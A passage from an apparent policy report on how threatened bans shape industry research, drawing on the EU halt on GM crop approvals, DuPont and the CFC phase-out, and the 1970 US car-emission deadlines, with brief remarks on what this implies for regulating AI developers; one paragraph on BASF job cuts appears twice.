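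Carpenter's argument also assumes that the regulator's experiments are unbiased and that the firm can't foresee their results. Medicines meet these conditions, but AI may not. A drug company can't train a molecule to do well in a trial, but an AI developer that knows the test can train the model on it, and buyers would then learn very little from a pass. This makes Stern's remedy hard to apply to AI. The FDA could publish exactly what evidence it wanted from device makers without weakening its reviews, because the device still had to work in patients. An AI regulator that published its tests in the same detail would shorten its reviews but also weaken them.

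## The European halt on genetically modified crops

European governments stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops in October 1998, without passing a law against them, and the halt lasted until May 2004. During that time, a company that applied to sell one in the European Union could not expect a decision, whereas a drug company that applied to the FDA could, even if it took years. The halt is closer to a threat than the American drug laws were, because firms had no written ban and were reacting to how they expected governments to behave.

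### How approvals stopped

Under a 1990 directive, a firm needed approval before it could sell a GM crop anywhere in the EU. The EU granted its last approval for planting before the halt in October 1998. In June 1999 the governments of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would have new authorisations suspended until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Seven other governments, including Germany and Spain, said they would not authorise any GM product until it had been shown not to harm health or the environment. Both statements appear in Europaudvalget's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999), a Danish parliamentary document.

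Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, called the halt a de facto moratorium but added that legally "we cannot call it that", according to Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999). The European Commission, the EU's executive, objected that the law obliged it to keep processing applications, BioWorld reported at the time. But the halt probably needed the Commission's cooperation. Under voting rules adopted in 1999, the Commission had to adopt its own proposal if the governments could not agree for or against it. Five reluctant governments could delay a crop, but they would have struggled to block every crop for years if the Commission had persisted.

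The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization in 2003. The EU denied that any moratorium existed. The US Trade Representative's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* records that the WTO panel found there had been one from June 1999 to August 2003, and that it had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products in the complaint. According to InforMEA's *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006), the panel concluded that the five governments, the Commission or both had prevented approvals through what they did or failed to do.

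The five governments had made lifting the halt conditional on an EU labelling law, so seed companies could not shorten it by testing their crops more thoroughly. The companies therefore faced the equivalent of an unconditional ban of unknown length, which gave them no reason to spend more on safety.

### Why approvals for cultivation stayed rare

The Commission ended the halt on 19 May 2004, when it authorised Bt11 sweetcorn from the Swiss company Syngenta for ten years. Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn* (2004) explains that the governments had failed to reach the required majority either way, which left the decision to the Commission. The approval covered only imports and sales, so farmers still could not grow the crop in Europe.

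The European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) reports that governments had never reached a qualified majority for or against a GM crop since new rules took effect in 2003. Such deadlock was rare in similar EU committees, where only 82 of 1,946 votes in 2012 ended without a majority. In 1998, ten countries voted to approve MON810, an insect-resistant maize from the American company Monsanto, and one voted against. In 2014, five countries supported another insect-resistant maize, known as 1507, and 19 opposed it. Between 1990 and 2015, the EU authorised only three GM crops for cultivation, and by 2015 only MON810 was still authorised.

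The European Commission noted that governments' objections were mostly not scientific, so a firm could satisfy the EU's food safety agency and still not get its crop approved. Since 2015, EU law has let a country prohibit an approved crop on non-scientific grounds such as land use, farm policy or socio-economic effects, according to the Commission's *GMO authorisations for cultivation*. Greens/EFA's *GM maize for cultivation* reports that 17 countries had banned growing GM maize by March 2017.

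Imports for animal feed fared much better. In 2013 the EU imported more than 60% of the plant protein it needed, mostly as soya from countries where about 90% of the soybean area was planted with GM varieties. European farmers could buy crops that they were not allowed to grow, so a seed company could still earn money from European demand by selling its seeds in Brazil or Argentina, provided that the EU had approved the variety for import.

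### Field trials and cancelled projects

A new GM plant takes 8–12 years of research and development. Companies must notify a national authority before starting a field trial in the EU. Companies and institutes filed 254 notifications in 1998, 61 in 2001 and an estimated 33 in 2002, a fall of 87% in four years. The figures come from a European Commission investigation that *Nature Biotechnology* reported in 2003. The campaign group GMWatch reposted the article as *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (2003).

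Lheureux and Menrad (2004), in *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, attribute the drop mainly to the moratorium. American companies were notifying 900–1,100 trials a year at the time, but the two counts aren't comparable, because the United States requires a new notification every year and a European one covers 2.6 years on average. After allowing for this, Lheureux and Menrad found no American decline of similar size. Because the European figures count new trials and some older ones were still running in 2001, field activity would have fallen more slowly than notifications.

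The Commission's investigators also surveyed companies and research institutions. Two-thirds of the large companies had cancelled at least one GM research project since 1998, compared with at most a quarter of the universities and public institutes. Both groups faced the same public hostility, but only the companies needed to sell a crop to recover their costs. The gap therefore suggests that losing the market mattered more than the hostility. About 22% of respondents gave legal uncertainty as their main reason for cancelling, according to *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*, published by CORDIS, the EU's research news service. Respondents also mentioned low public acceptance and an uncertain market. Public bodies more often cited a lack of funding or doubts that the science would work.

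Laboratory work held up better than field trials in at least one area. About 11% of European laboratory projects aimed to make plants produce medically useful compounds, but the EU received only 16 notifications for field trials of such plants in eleven years. The US government authorised 315 such trials over roughly the same period. A firm can continue a laboratory project at low cost while it waits to see what the law will allow, but a field trial costs much more and makes sense only if a product may follow.

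Joyce Tait, who directed a genomics research centre at Edinburgh University, thought that companies were holding off until the new rules arrived. The Commission's researchers agreed and predicted a surge of trials once the labelling and traceability laws were in place. If firms had only postponed their investment, much of it should have come back after 2004. But approvals for cultivation stayed rare under the new laws, so the uncertainty continued. Lheureux and Menrad had warned that small firms would probably not return after a long pause, and that large ones would continue to move their research abroad.

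### BASF's partial move to North Carolina

The German chemical company BASF spent 13 years getting approval for Amflora, a potato grown for industrial starch. Opposition in Germany was so strong that the company had to keep its test sites under constant guard, according to Deutsche Welle's *Giving in?* (2012). In January 2012, less than two years after the approval, BASF announced that it would stop selling Amflora in Europe and move its plant-science headquarters from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Research Triangle Park, North Carolina.

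According to BASF's press release, which GMWatch reposted, Limburgerhof had 157 plant-science employees and would keep 11. BASF would also close its sites in Gatersleben, Germany, which had 57 employees, and Svalöv, Sweden, which had six. TechNewsLit reports that the company would transfer 123 positions, mainly to Raleigh, and cut another 78 over two years. Europe would lose about 140 positions. If all 78 cuts were in Europe, only about 62 of the 123 transferred positions, roughly half, left the continent.

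They could stay because BASF kept its laboratories in Berlin and Ghent, Belgium. Along with Raleigh, these became its main centres for plant research, according to Potato Business' *BASF to concentrate plant biotechnology activities on main markets in America*. BASF stopped developing crops meant only for European fields. These included Amflora, two other starch potatoes and Fortuna, a potato that resists late blight, according to Spudman's *BASF moving subsidiary & stopping GM development* (2012). It also stopped work on a wheat that resisted fungal disease. It continued the approval process for potatoes already under review, which cost little compared with development and meant it might still sell them later.

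Bayer CropScience, another German developer, kept its research in Ghent. In Laursen's *BASF moves GM crop research to US*, its spokesman said Europe was still an excellent place to do research, and the problem was selling the technology there. Scientists in Ghent could develop maize for Iowa, so the barrier to sales in Europe gave Bayer no reason to close its laboratory there. The headquarters and the staff who turned research into products had more reason to be near customers (a later section covers whether AI companies could relocate in the same way).

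The move did not protect the business from further cuts. In 2016 BASF announced plans to cut half of its roughly 700 jobs in plant-biotechnology research, including 180 in Europe and 140 in North America. It described the cuts as part of a regular review of its research (BASF, 2016). European law can't easily explain the North American cuts, so part of the European decline may also have had ordinary commercial causes.

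BASF (2016) reported that 180 of the job losses were in Europe and 140 in North America, and described them as part of a regular review of its research. European law can't easily explain the North American cuts, so part of the European decline may also have had ordinary commercial causes.

### Fewer crops with improved quality, including outside Europe

Most early GM crops helped farmers by resisting insects or weedkillers. Developers also worked on improving product quality, such as better nutrition, slower ripening or starch that was easier to process. Graff, Zilberman and Bennett (2009) traced the history of 558 of these quality innovations and surveyed another 49 that developers expected to complete by 2015. The number of quality innovations had been expected to grow through the 1990s, but it levelled off around 1998 and then fell, according to UC Davis' *Regulatory Woes Blocked Flow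 of Agbiotech Innovations*. David Zilberman linked the drop most closely to the European halt and its effect on regulators in other countries.

A ban in one large market can reduce research elsewhere because a firm pays for most of its research once, however many countries it sells in. The Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* (2026) puts the average cost of developing and authorising a new GM trait at $115 million. Suppose a trait would earn $90 million in the Americas and $50 million in Europe. The firm would develop the trait if it could sell in both markets but drop it if Europe were closed, so farmers in the Americas would lose it too. A trait that would earn $500 million in the Americas would go ahead either way. Crops with improved quality often have small markets, and growers must pay to keep them separate from the ordinary harvest, so firms are more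 likely to drop them.

Trade and imitation can have the same effect. Farmers who export grain have reason to avoid a variety that Europe has not approved, even if their own government has. Other governments also copied Europe's rules. Graff, Hochman and colleagues (2015) point out that low-income countries did so even though their farmers and poor consumers had more to lose from doing without the crops.

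The evidence that the halt caused the drop in quality innovations is weaker than the evidence on field trials. The 2009 study has no unaffected comparison group, since a halt in Europe could reduce research everywhere, and the Council for Biotechnology Information, an industry body, paid for part of it. Lheureux and Menrad found that European trials of genetically modified crops had been declining since 1995, three years before approvals stopped. They saw the same decline in the United States and took it as a sign that these crops were difficult to develop and sell. The halt probably made an existing decline worse, but the timing doesn't show by how much.

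### Public rejection as a rival cause

Firms might have abandoned GM crops in Europe even if governments had kept approving them. In a survey the Commission published in 2003, just over half of Europeans thought GM food was dangerous. Many retailers chose not to stock it. When BASF left Limburgerhof, it cited a lack of acceptance among "the majority of consumers, farmers and politicians". Monsanto shelved its GM wheat for lack of demand on 10 May 2004, nine days before the Commission lifted the halt, as CORDIS's *Commission give the green light to GM crop* reports.

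But some European buyers did want GM crops. Livestock farmers used GM feed on a large scale because it was cheap and available. In Spain, where the law allowed it, farmers planted about 137,000 hectares of MON810 maize in 2013. BASF also gave regulation as one reason for moving operations to the U.S. ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012) quotes Peter Eckes, the head of its plant-science business, blaming "the socio-political climate and the regulatory conditions".

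Graff and colleagues question whether consumers' attitudes came first. They cite research that found no significant difference between European and American attitudes at first. They suggest that policy and the interests of chemical manufacturers, whose pesticides competed with GM seeds, may have helped turn Europeans against the crops. Their argument is mostly about who stood to gain, and it doesn't show that the manufacturers changed public opinion.

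Public opposition led governments to block genetically modified crops and shops to refuse them, so it is hard to separate how much each reduced cultivation in Europe. Rejection by shoppers matters most for foods with improved quality, which have to appeal to them directly. It matters much less for maize fed to animals, and the approval barrier is probably the main reason European farmers grow so little genetically modified maize.

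### Gene-edited crops and the 2026 rules

In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the existing GM law covers gene-edited plants, even if the editing only alters the plant's own DNA and adds no genes from another species. This ruling provides a somewhat cleaner test because it changed the law on a known date without any sudden change in public opinion.

Two years later, Jorasch (2020) surveyed 62 plant-breeding companies in *Potential, Challenges, and Threats for the Application of New Breeding Techniques*. About 40% of the small and medium-sized companies and 33% of the large ones had stopped or reduced their research on gene editing and similar techniques. All the large companies had shifted product development toward markets outside the EU, compared with about 20% of the smaller ones. Around half of the smaller companies had kept at least some projects at the same level. Many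 used gene editing to find out what a gene does, which doesn't produce a plant that needs approval.

These results resemble the earlier halt, in that product development moved away while basic research continued. But only about six of the companies were large, so "33%" means two of them. Euroseeds, the seed industry's trade association and Jorasch's employer, ran the survey to give the Commission evidence while it considered changing the law, so the companies had a reason to exaggerate. Academic laboratories seem to have responded differently. *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* examined 33 articles on trials of gene-edited plants from 2018 to 2023 and found no general sign that European laboratories had moved their trials to more permissive countries.

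The EU adopted new rules for gene-edited plants on 17 June 2026. They took effect in July but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old law covers these plants until then. According to the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*, the rules create two categories. Category 1 covers plants with changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once an authority has verified this, the law treats them like conventional plants. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes, which still need a risk assessment, authorisation and GM labelling. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or kill insects go into category 2 automatically. Older GM crops with genes from other species stay under the existing law.

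There is little sign yet of new investment in response. In the 2020 survey, all the large companies, 86% of the medium-sized ones and nearly 70% of the small ones said they would invest in gene editing, or invest more, if the EU stopped treating the plants as GM crops. These were statements of intent from companies that wanted the change. The Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for lighter regulation, expects soybeans from the American company Inari to reach the EU soon after mid-2028 and new investment to produce more crops over the following decade. It names no investment that firms have already made because of the rules.

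The European Commission has until July 2028 to adopt the acts that will set out what information companies must submit. It has not yet done so, and firms may still be waiting for those details. Some firms could also have invested earlier, since the Commission proposed the change in July 2023. A study that used 2028 as its starting point would miss any such investment.

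## The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

The threat of a ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) emerged in the 1970s, faded around 1980 and returned in 1986. DuPont, an American chemical company and the largest CFC maker, started, stopped and resumed its research on substitutes at nearly the same times. This is the closest thing to an experiment in which the threat of a ban is removed and then restored.

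CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They don't burn, have low toxicity and cost little to make. After chemists at General Motors discovered them in the 1920s, manufacturers put them into refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and used them to clean electronic parts. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, put DuPont's share in the mid-1970s at more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

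### The first threat and its end

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. DuPont pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant danger, and asked Congress to wait two or three years for that research.

Spray cans were the first target, and companies began to give up CFC propellants before the law required it. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, did so in 1975, and others followed. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that almost every American company had switched by 1978, when federal agencies banned non-essential uses. The switch needed little research because cheaper propellants and pump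 sprays already existed.

The ban still hurt DuPont. Most European governments refused to copy it, so producers such as Britain's ICI went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market, and that idle capacity kept inflation-adjusted CFC prices flat for more than a decade.

Refrigeration and air conditioning needed new chemicals. DuPont spent about $70 million researching substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. The company picked out HFC-134a, a chlorine-free relative of CFCs, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, according to an essay by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. for Dialogue Earth. Also in 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending its controls to other uses and eventually banning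 CFCs altogether.

The threat then faded. The National Academy of Sciences, which had predicted that CFCs would destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, cut its estimate to 2–4% in reports of 1982 and 1983. The Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, had little interest in new environmental rules. DuPont stopped funding substitutes. Edward Parson, who wrote a standard history of the ozone treaty, says in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) that every other producer also stopped within a year. He dates the fading of the threat to 1979–80, which is slightly early given the EPA's proposal. A Greenpeace paper, *Du Pont*, dates the company's halt to after Reagan took office.

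DuPont gave a commercial explanation. Its scientists had found several replacements that were too toxic or too expensive, and Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that they could never compete on price. But a more expensive substitute can sell if the law removes the cheaper product. Once DuPont stopped expecting a ban (when *c* in the first section's model fell close to zero), it had no reason to expect customers for a substitute.

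### The threat returns

British scientists reported in 1985 that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. They had no proof that CFCs were to blame, but the "ozone hole" revived concern about them. By 1986 EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division and the head of the industry's lobby group thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

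DuPont resumed its research that year, before governments had agreed on any limits. In September it backed an international limit on CFC production. A year later, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their CFC use by 1998.

| Year | The threat | DuPont |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | Ozone hypothesis; US ban on most CFC sprays (1978) | Spends about $70 million on substitutes; picks out HFC-134a (1976) |
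| 1980 | EPA proposes controls on all uses | Patents a process for making HFC-134a |
| 1981–85 | Forecasts of ozone loss fall; Reagan administration opposes new rules | Stops the research |
| 1986 | EPA and environmental groups demand deep cuts | Resumes the research; backs an international limit |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol: half by 1998 | Expands the research |
| 1988 | Scientists link the ozone hole to CFCs | Commits over $30 million; says it will stop making CFCs |
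| 1989 | Protocol enters into force; Europe and the US back a full phase-out | Commits over $45 million |
| 1990 | London amendment: none by 2000 | Plans to start commercial production of HFC-134a |
| 1992 | Copenhagen amendment: none by 1996 | Develops blends for cars, shops and homes |

Spread evenly over five years, DuPont's $70 million comes to $14 million a year, or about $27 million in 1988 prices. On that assumption, DuPont spent nearly as much each year under a threat that never became a general ban as it did in 1988 under a signed treaty. The comparison may be less exact than it looks, because the $70 million figure comes from trade magazines of the late 1980s and Parson describes the early work as preliminary.

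The science changed at the same times as the politics, so the effect of the threat is hard to isolate. DuPont's managers may have worried less about ozone in 1982 and more in 1986, and there is no similar company that faced no threat to compare DuPont with. The restart is evidence against one other explanation, that DuPont gave up in 1981 simply because the chemistry looked hopeless. Parson reports that DuPont told an EPA workshop in 1986 exactly what it had said in 1979, since it had done no research in between, so the chemistry looked no better when DuPont went back to it.

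The pause also made a ban harder to justify. In 1979 DuPont had said that any serious alternative would need ten years of research and cost at least twice as much as CFCs. That remained true as long as nobody did the research. This worked like regulatory hold-up, whether or not DuPont planned it. In 1986, however, environmental groups and EPA officials persuaded people that the same statement meant some substitutes would work, given several years and a higher price.

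### Patents and articles before and after the treaty

*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) is the first quantitative study of whether the treaty caused the research that followed it. Dugoua searched American patents and scientific journals for the names of 14 candidate substitutes. For comparison, she used a list of hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, that industry uses in similar ways but that have no connection with ozone. She kept the 28 pollutants whose trends before 1987 were closest to those of the substitutes, and compared the two groups up to 1992 for patents and 1995 for articles.

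| Method | Extra patents a year | Extra articles a year |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences, for the average substitute | 21 (almost 400%) | 13 (576%) |
| Synthetic control, for all 14 substitutes together | 84 (135%) | 49 (177%) |

The second method, synthetic control, compares the substitutes with a weighted mix of pollutants that matches their record up to 1985. It gives a much smaller rise of 135%, partly because 40% of the patents name more than one substitute and the first method counts these patents once for each substitute. Synthetic control counts each patent only once, so its figure is a better estimate of the increase in inventions, and it still means that patenting more than doubled.

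An earlier study estimated that capping CFC production would raise prices by 500–1,000%. Combined with the 135% increase in patents, that implies about 1.4–2.7% more patents for each 10% rise in price. Economists have found responses of a similar size when energy prices rise.

Dugoua's results held when she gave more weight to patents that others cited often or that mentioned a substitute many times, and when she accounted for firms building on earlier patents. Monthly patent counts rose gradually after governments signed the treaty, which suggests that most firms had not secretly developed substitutes and waited for a treaty to patent them. Only the American producers DuPont and Allied showed signs of a head start, since both applied within weeks for patents that later inventors cited heavily. Patents rose for substitutes with purely industrial uses, such as large chillers, as well as for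 those in products that shoppers buy, which suggests that consumer pressure did not cause the increase.

The treaty also drew in new firms. Of the 566 firms that patented on the substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43% of the patents. By contrast, the American approval rules for medicines had reduced the number of innovating firms.

The study has some weaknesses. Dugoua chose the comparison chemicals for their similar trends, so the parallel trends before 1987 are weaker evidence than they appear. Twelve of the 14 substitutes come from a list that the industry's own testing programme used in December 1988, after firms had already decided which molecules to pursue. This probably exaggerates the rise, though chemists had few plausible candidates to choose from. Some patents that mention a substitute also have little to do with replacing CFCs in refrigerators,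 including the most cited one, which covers an asthma inhaler.

The treaty's effect is also hard to separate from that of the threat that preceded it. DuPont resumed research in 1986, and some of that work must have led to patents after 1987, which Dugoua's method credits to the treaty. Her estimate also includes the effect of the later amendments. She argues that firms did not foresee much, because patent counts were flat until 1987 and the outcome of the negotiations was uncertain to the end. But the counts were also flat in the late 1970s, when DuPont was spending millions on research, so a researcher with only the patent data would conclude that the first threat had no effect.

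According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the protocol came into force on 1 January 1989. The rise in patents became statistically significant the same year, so firms must have done much of the research behind those patents earlier, when the cuts were only a commitment on paper.

### Whether rules or substitutes came first

Pielke (2012) draws the opposite lesson from the same history in *The Real Lessons of Ozone Depletion*. He argues that the invention of substitutes made effective political action possible, so governments that want a climate treaty should speed up innovation first. His main evidence is DuPont's 1980 patent and the more than 20 patents on alternatives that it applied for around the time of the treaty. *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011), a blog post about the dispute, quotes a lawyer who lobbied for a car-parts trade group in 1987. The lawyer recalled that the industry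 already knew that substitutes existed and that it could adapt to them, though they would cost more and probably cool a little less well.

Parson replies that all the advances that proved the substitutes workable came after governments had decided to halve CFC production, and that the threat of those cuts motivated the work. DuPont's behaviour supports him. In March 1988 the company said that alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. A year later it expected to start commercial production of HFC-134a by the end of 1990. A patent on one way of making a chemical doesn't show that it is safe to breathe, that a factory can make it cheaply or that a compressor will run on it. Producers had to establish all this, and from late 1987 they shared the cost of the toxicity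 tests.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since much depends on whether an "available" substitute is one a chemist can make or one a refrigerator company can buy. Chemists had known of these molecules since the 1930s, but DuPont seriously studied them as replacements only after CFCs came under suspicion. If substitutes made the 1987 treaty possible, the threat of a ban in the 1970s was part of the reason some of them had been developed.

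European producers suspected that DuPont backed international limits because it had made a secret breakthrough on substitutes. Parson traces this story to a 1993 article based on interviews with ICI executives, probably one that Maxwell wrote with Sanford Weiner. In a more careful 1997 article, Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont's progress on substitutes as limited, but argue that the company expected to beat its rivals at making them. CFCs were a cheap bulk product with poor margins. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few firms had the skill to produce them.

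The breakthrough story fits badly with what DuPont did during the negotiations. The company had offered to accept something like a freeze, and Parson says that DuPont and other American firms protested loudly when negotiators proposed a 50% cut. A company with a finished product ready would have had reason to welcome the larger cut. Commercial interest probably explains why DuPont preferred a treaty to strict American rules and didn't fight the treaty harder.

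In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely. Falkner argues that the panel's findings did not force this decision, and that the announcement made a complete ban seem feasible to governments. Once the industry's leader had said it would leave the market, other producers could no longer convincingly claim that a phase-out was impossible. The treaty's members agreed on a full phase-out two years later. Dugoua sees a general pattern in which a modest but binding cut leads to research, the research lowers the expected cost of the next cut, and governments then agree to it.

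### Why the ban did not end the business

Households and shops still needed refrigerators after the ban, and CFCs made up a small part of a refrigerator's price, so customers could afford a much more expensive chemical. They had no reason to buy one while CFCs were on sale, so the ban that removed DuPont's product also created a market for the replacement. European seed companies had no replacement to sell during the halt on GM crops.

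Producers also knew roughly what would satisfy the rules. Chemists could predict that a molecule with fewer chlorine atoms would do less damage to ozone, so research spending had a good chance of producing a legal chemical. Frontier AI developers have no comparable measure of how dangerous a model is.

The rules also covered competitors. The American aerosol ban had shifted sales to European producers, and DuPont supported the protocol only after American officials assured it that the treaty would give those producers no advantage. The protocol also restricted CFC trade with countries that did not join and threatened to ban imports of goods made with CFCs, so a producer would have gained little by moving abroad.

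Gradual deadlines gave firms time to develop the new chemicals and their customers time to wear out old equipment. DuPont had wanted 20 to 30 years for the phase-out, and the EPA wanted it completed in ten. Later amendments set earlier deadlines as substitutes improved, and some users could not keep up. American car makers had 140 million vehicles on the road whose air conditioners might need more CFCs. When DuPont planned to stop production in 1994, the US government asked it to continue for another year.

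DuPont kept less of the market than it had hoped. Electronics companies had called CFC-113, a cleaning solvent, essential, but they switched to water-based cleaning or changed their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Greenpeace helped a nearly bankrupt East German company launch a refrigerator cooled by hydrocarbons, and by 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German household market. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only 15% of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had switched to fluorinated replacements. Much of the innovation therefore happened among customers and did not involve Dugoua's 14 molecules.

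Some of the substitutes later faced restrictions too. The quickest replacements were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still contain chlorine and damage ozone, though less than CFCs do. DuPont planned to meet up to 40% of future demand with them. In 1990 it told Congress that even the possibility of rules on HCFCs would discourage research investment and so lead users to keep CFCs for longer. Yet firms had expanded production of HCFC-22, the most common HCFC, despite scientists' warnings in 1988 that it might soon become unacceptable. Congress limited HCFCs despite DuPont's objection, and the treaty's members added them to the controlled list in 1992. In 2016 they agreed to cut HFCs as well, including HFC-134a, because these gases warm the climate.

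## The 1970 US car-emission deadlines

In December 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in car exhaust by about 90% within five or six years, and barred them from selling new cars that exceeded the limits. The catalytic converter, a device that burns off pollutants in the exhaust pipe, arrived on 1975 models. The limits took full effect five or six years late, and one of them was much weaker by then. DuPont stopped its research on CFC substitutes when the threat of a ban faded, but carmakers could doubt their ban even while it was law, because three companies built most of the country's cars and the government could hardly close all three.

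### A limit that almost no car could meet

Earlier laws were less demanding. From 1965 the federal government could set limits that existing technology could meet, and California began in much the same way. This gave carmakers little reason to develop new technology. According to the Air & Waste Management Association (2009), they used none of the four devices that independent companies developed for California. Many of those companies then left the field because they thought the state's process was too unreliable to justify the investment. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls, and they settled.

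Congress lost patience and itself set the limits, deadlines and enforcement, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by MECA, the trade association of emission-control makers. Hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions had to fall 90% from 1970 levels in 1975 models, and nitrogen oxide emissions 90% from 1971 levels in 1976 models. Cars had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. The EPA could suspend the 1975 limits once, for one year, if a firm had tried in good faith to meet them and showed that the technology was not available. The EPA also had to find the delay essential to the public interest, and a National Academy of Sciences study must not have indicated otherwise.

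The threat was therefore conditional, but nobody yet knew how to meet the condition.

### The one-year delay

Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) asked for the suspension in spring 1972. Carmakers and catalyst makers had tested about 500 cars. Only one had met both limits, and it had not run 50,000 miles. The National Academy of Sciences had concluded that the technology was not yet available. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused the requests anyway, predicting from adjusted test data that the firms could comply in time.

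The four American firms sued. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews such decisions, sent the matter back to the EPA. The judges thought the agency's prediction depended on too many unexplained assumptions. For example, it had assumed that emissions from Ford's cars would fall between 4,000 and 50,000 miles, while the National Academy expected them to rise to two and a half times as much. The judges also reasoned that an unnecessary one-year delay would add little pollution, because 1974 cars were already much cleaner than older ones, while an impossible limit could cripple an industry that supported about one job in seven. They added that the EPA's power to close the industry "would undoubtedly never be exercised". Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's main sponsor, had told the Senate that he expected Congress to act if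 a shutdown were in sight.

Ruckelshaus granted the delay in April 1973. In his decision, which the Senate Committee on Public Works (1973) reprinted as *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency*, he estimated how much of each firm's sales could meet the original limits. The figures were at least 93% for GM, 55% for Ford, 26% for American Motors and International Harvester, and 0% for Chrysler. That came to about 66% of the industry's sales, which he considered too little to supply the country with cars.

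Ruckelshaus gave even more weight to the risk of breakdowns in production. Carmakers had committed money to factories and tools for catalysts while still designing the catalysts, and had cut their usual trial runs short. A company that made catalyst containers warned of the same problem, even though it stood to lose from a delay. Ruckelshaus therefore set interim limits that in effect required catalysts on cars sold in California, about 10% of the national market. He thought most models sold elsewhere could comply without catalysts.

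| Limits in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1975 models, most of the country (interim) | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1975 models, California (interim) | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original law | 0.41 (1975) | 3.4 (1975) | 0.4 (1976) |
| After the 1977 amendments | 0.41 (1980) | 3.4 (1981) | 1.0 (1981) |

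### Later postponements

The deadlines kept slipping after the ruling, although the court had insisted that its decision was no argument for further delays and had suggested that one safety valve would make the 1976 deadline firmer. By June 1977 the industry was asking Congress for its fourth extension, and the leaders of GM and the United Auto Workers union were lobbying for it together. Congress agreed that year to the dates in the last row of the table, and allowed cars to emit two and a half times as much nitrogen oxide as the 1970 law would have.

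In 1972 the carmakers could fairly say that nobody knew how to meet the limits, but by 1977 that was much less convincing. Muskie (1977), in *Auto Emissions Fact Sheet*, listed nine current models, from all four American carmakers, that already met the tighter limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide that his committee proposed for 1979. Volvo was selling a car in California with a three-way catalyst, which also removes nitrogen oxides, for an extra $25–50. Muskie was defending his own bill and presumably chose his examples to suit it. He also complained that the EPA had granted every waiver the carmakers sought, although it had refused one in 1972. But he was probably right that the industry would adopt better technology only if the law required it.

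### How firms can hold up a regulator

This is the problem of regulatory hold-up. Gersbach and Glazer (1999), in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, trace it to rules that work only if firms first make irreversible investments. If firms don't invest, the regulator must either drop the rule or do great damage. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, analysed the carmakers' behaviour as a game.

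Suppose, with invented numbers, that two carmakers, A and B, each earn $10 billion if both sell cars. A clean engine costs $3 billion to develop and always works. If only one firm has a clean engine, the regulator bans the other firm's cars, because people can still buy cars from the first. The remaining firm then earns $12 billion before development costs, rather than $20 billion, because it can't expand its factories quickly. If neither firm has a clean engine, the regulator drops the limit.

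| Profit in $ billion | B develops the engine | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A develops the engine | A 7, B 7 | A 9, B 0 |
| A does nothing | A 0, B 9 | A 10, B 10 |

If A expects B to do nothing, A earns $10 billion by doing nothing and $9 billion by developing the engine. B faces the same choice. So neither firm invests, the regulator gives in, and each firm is $3 billion better off than if both had complied.

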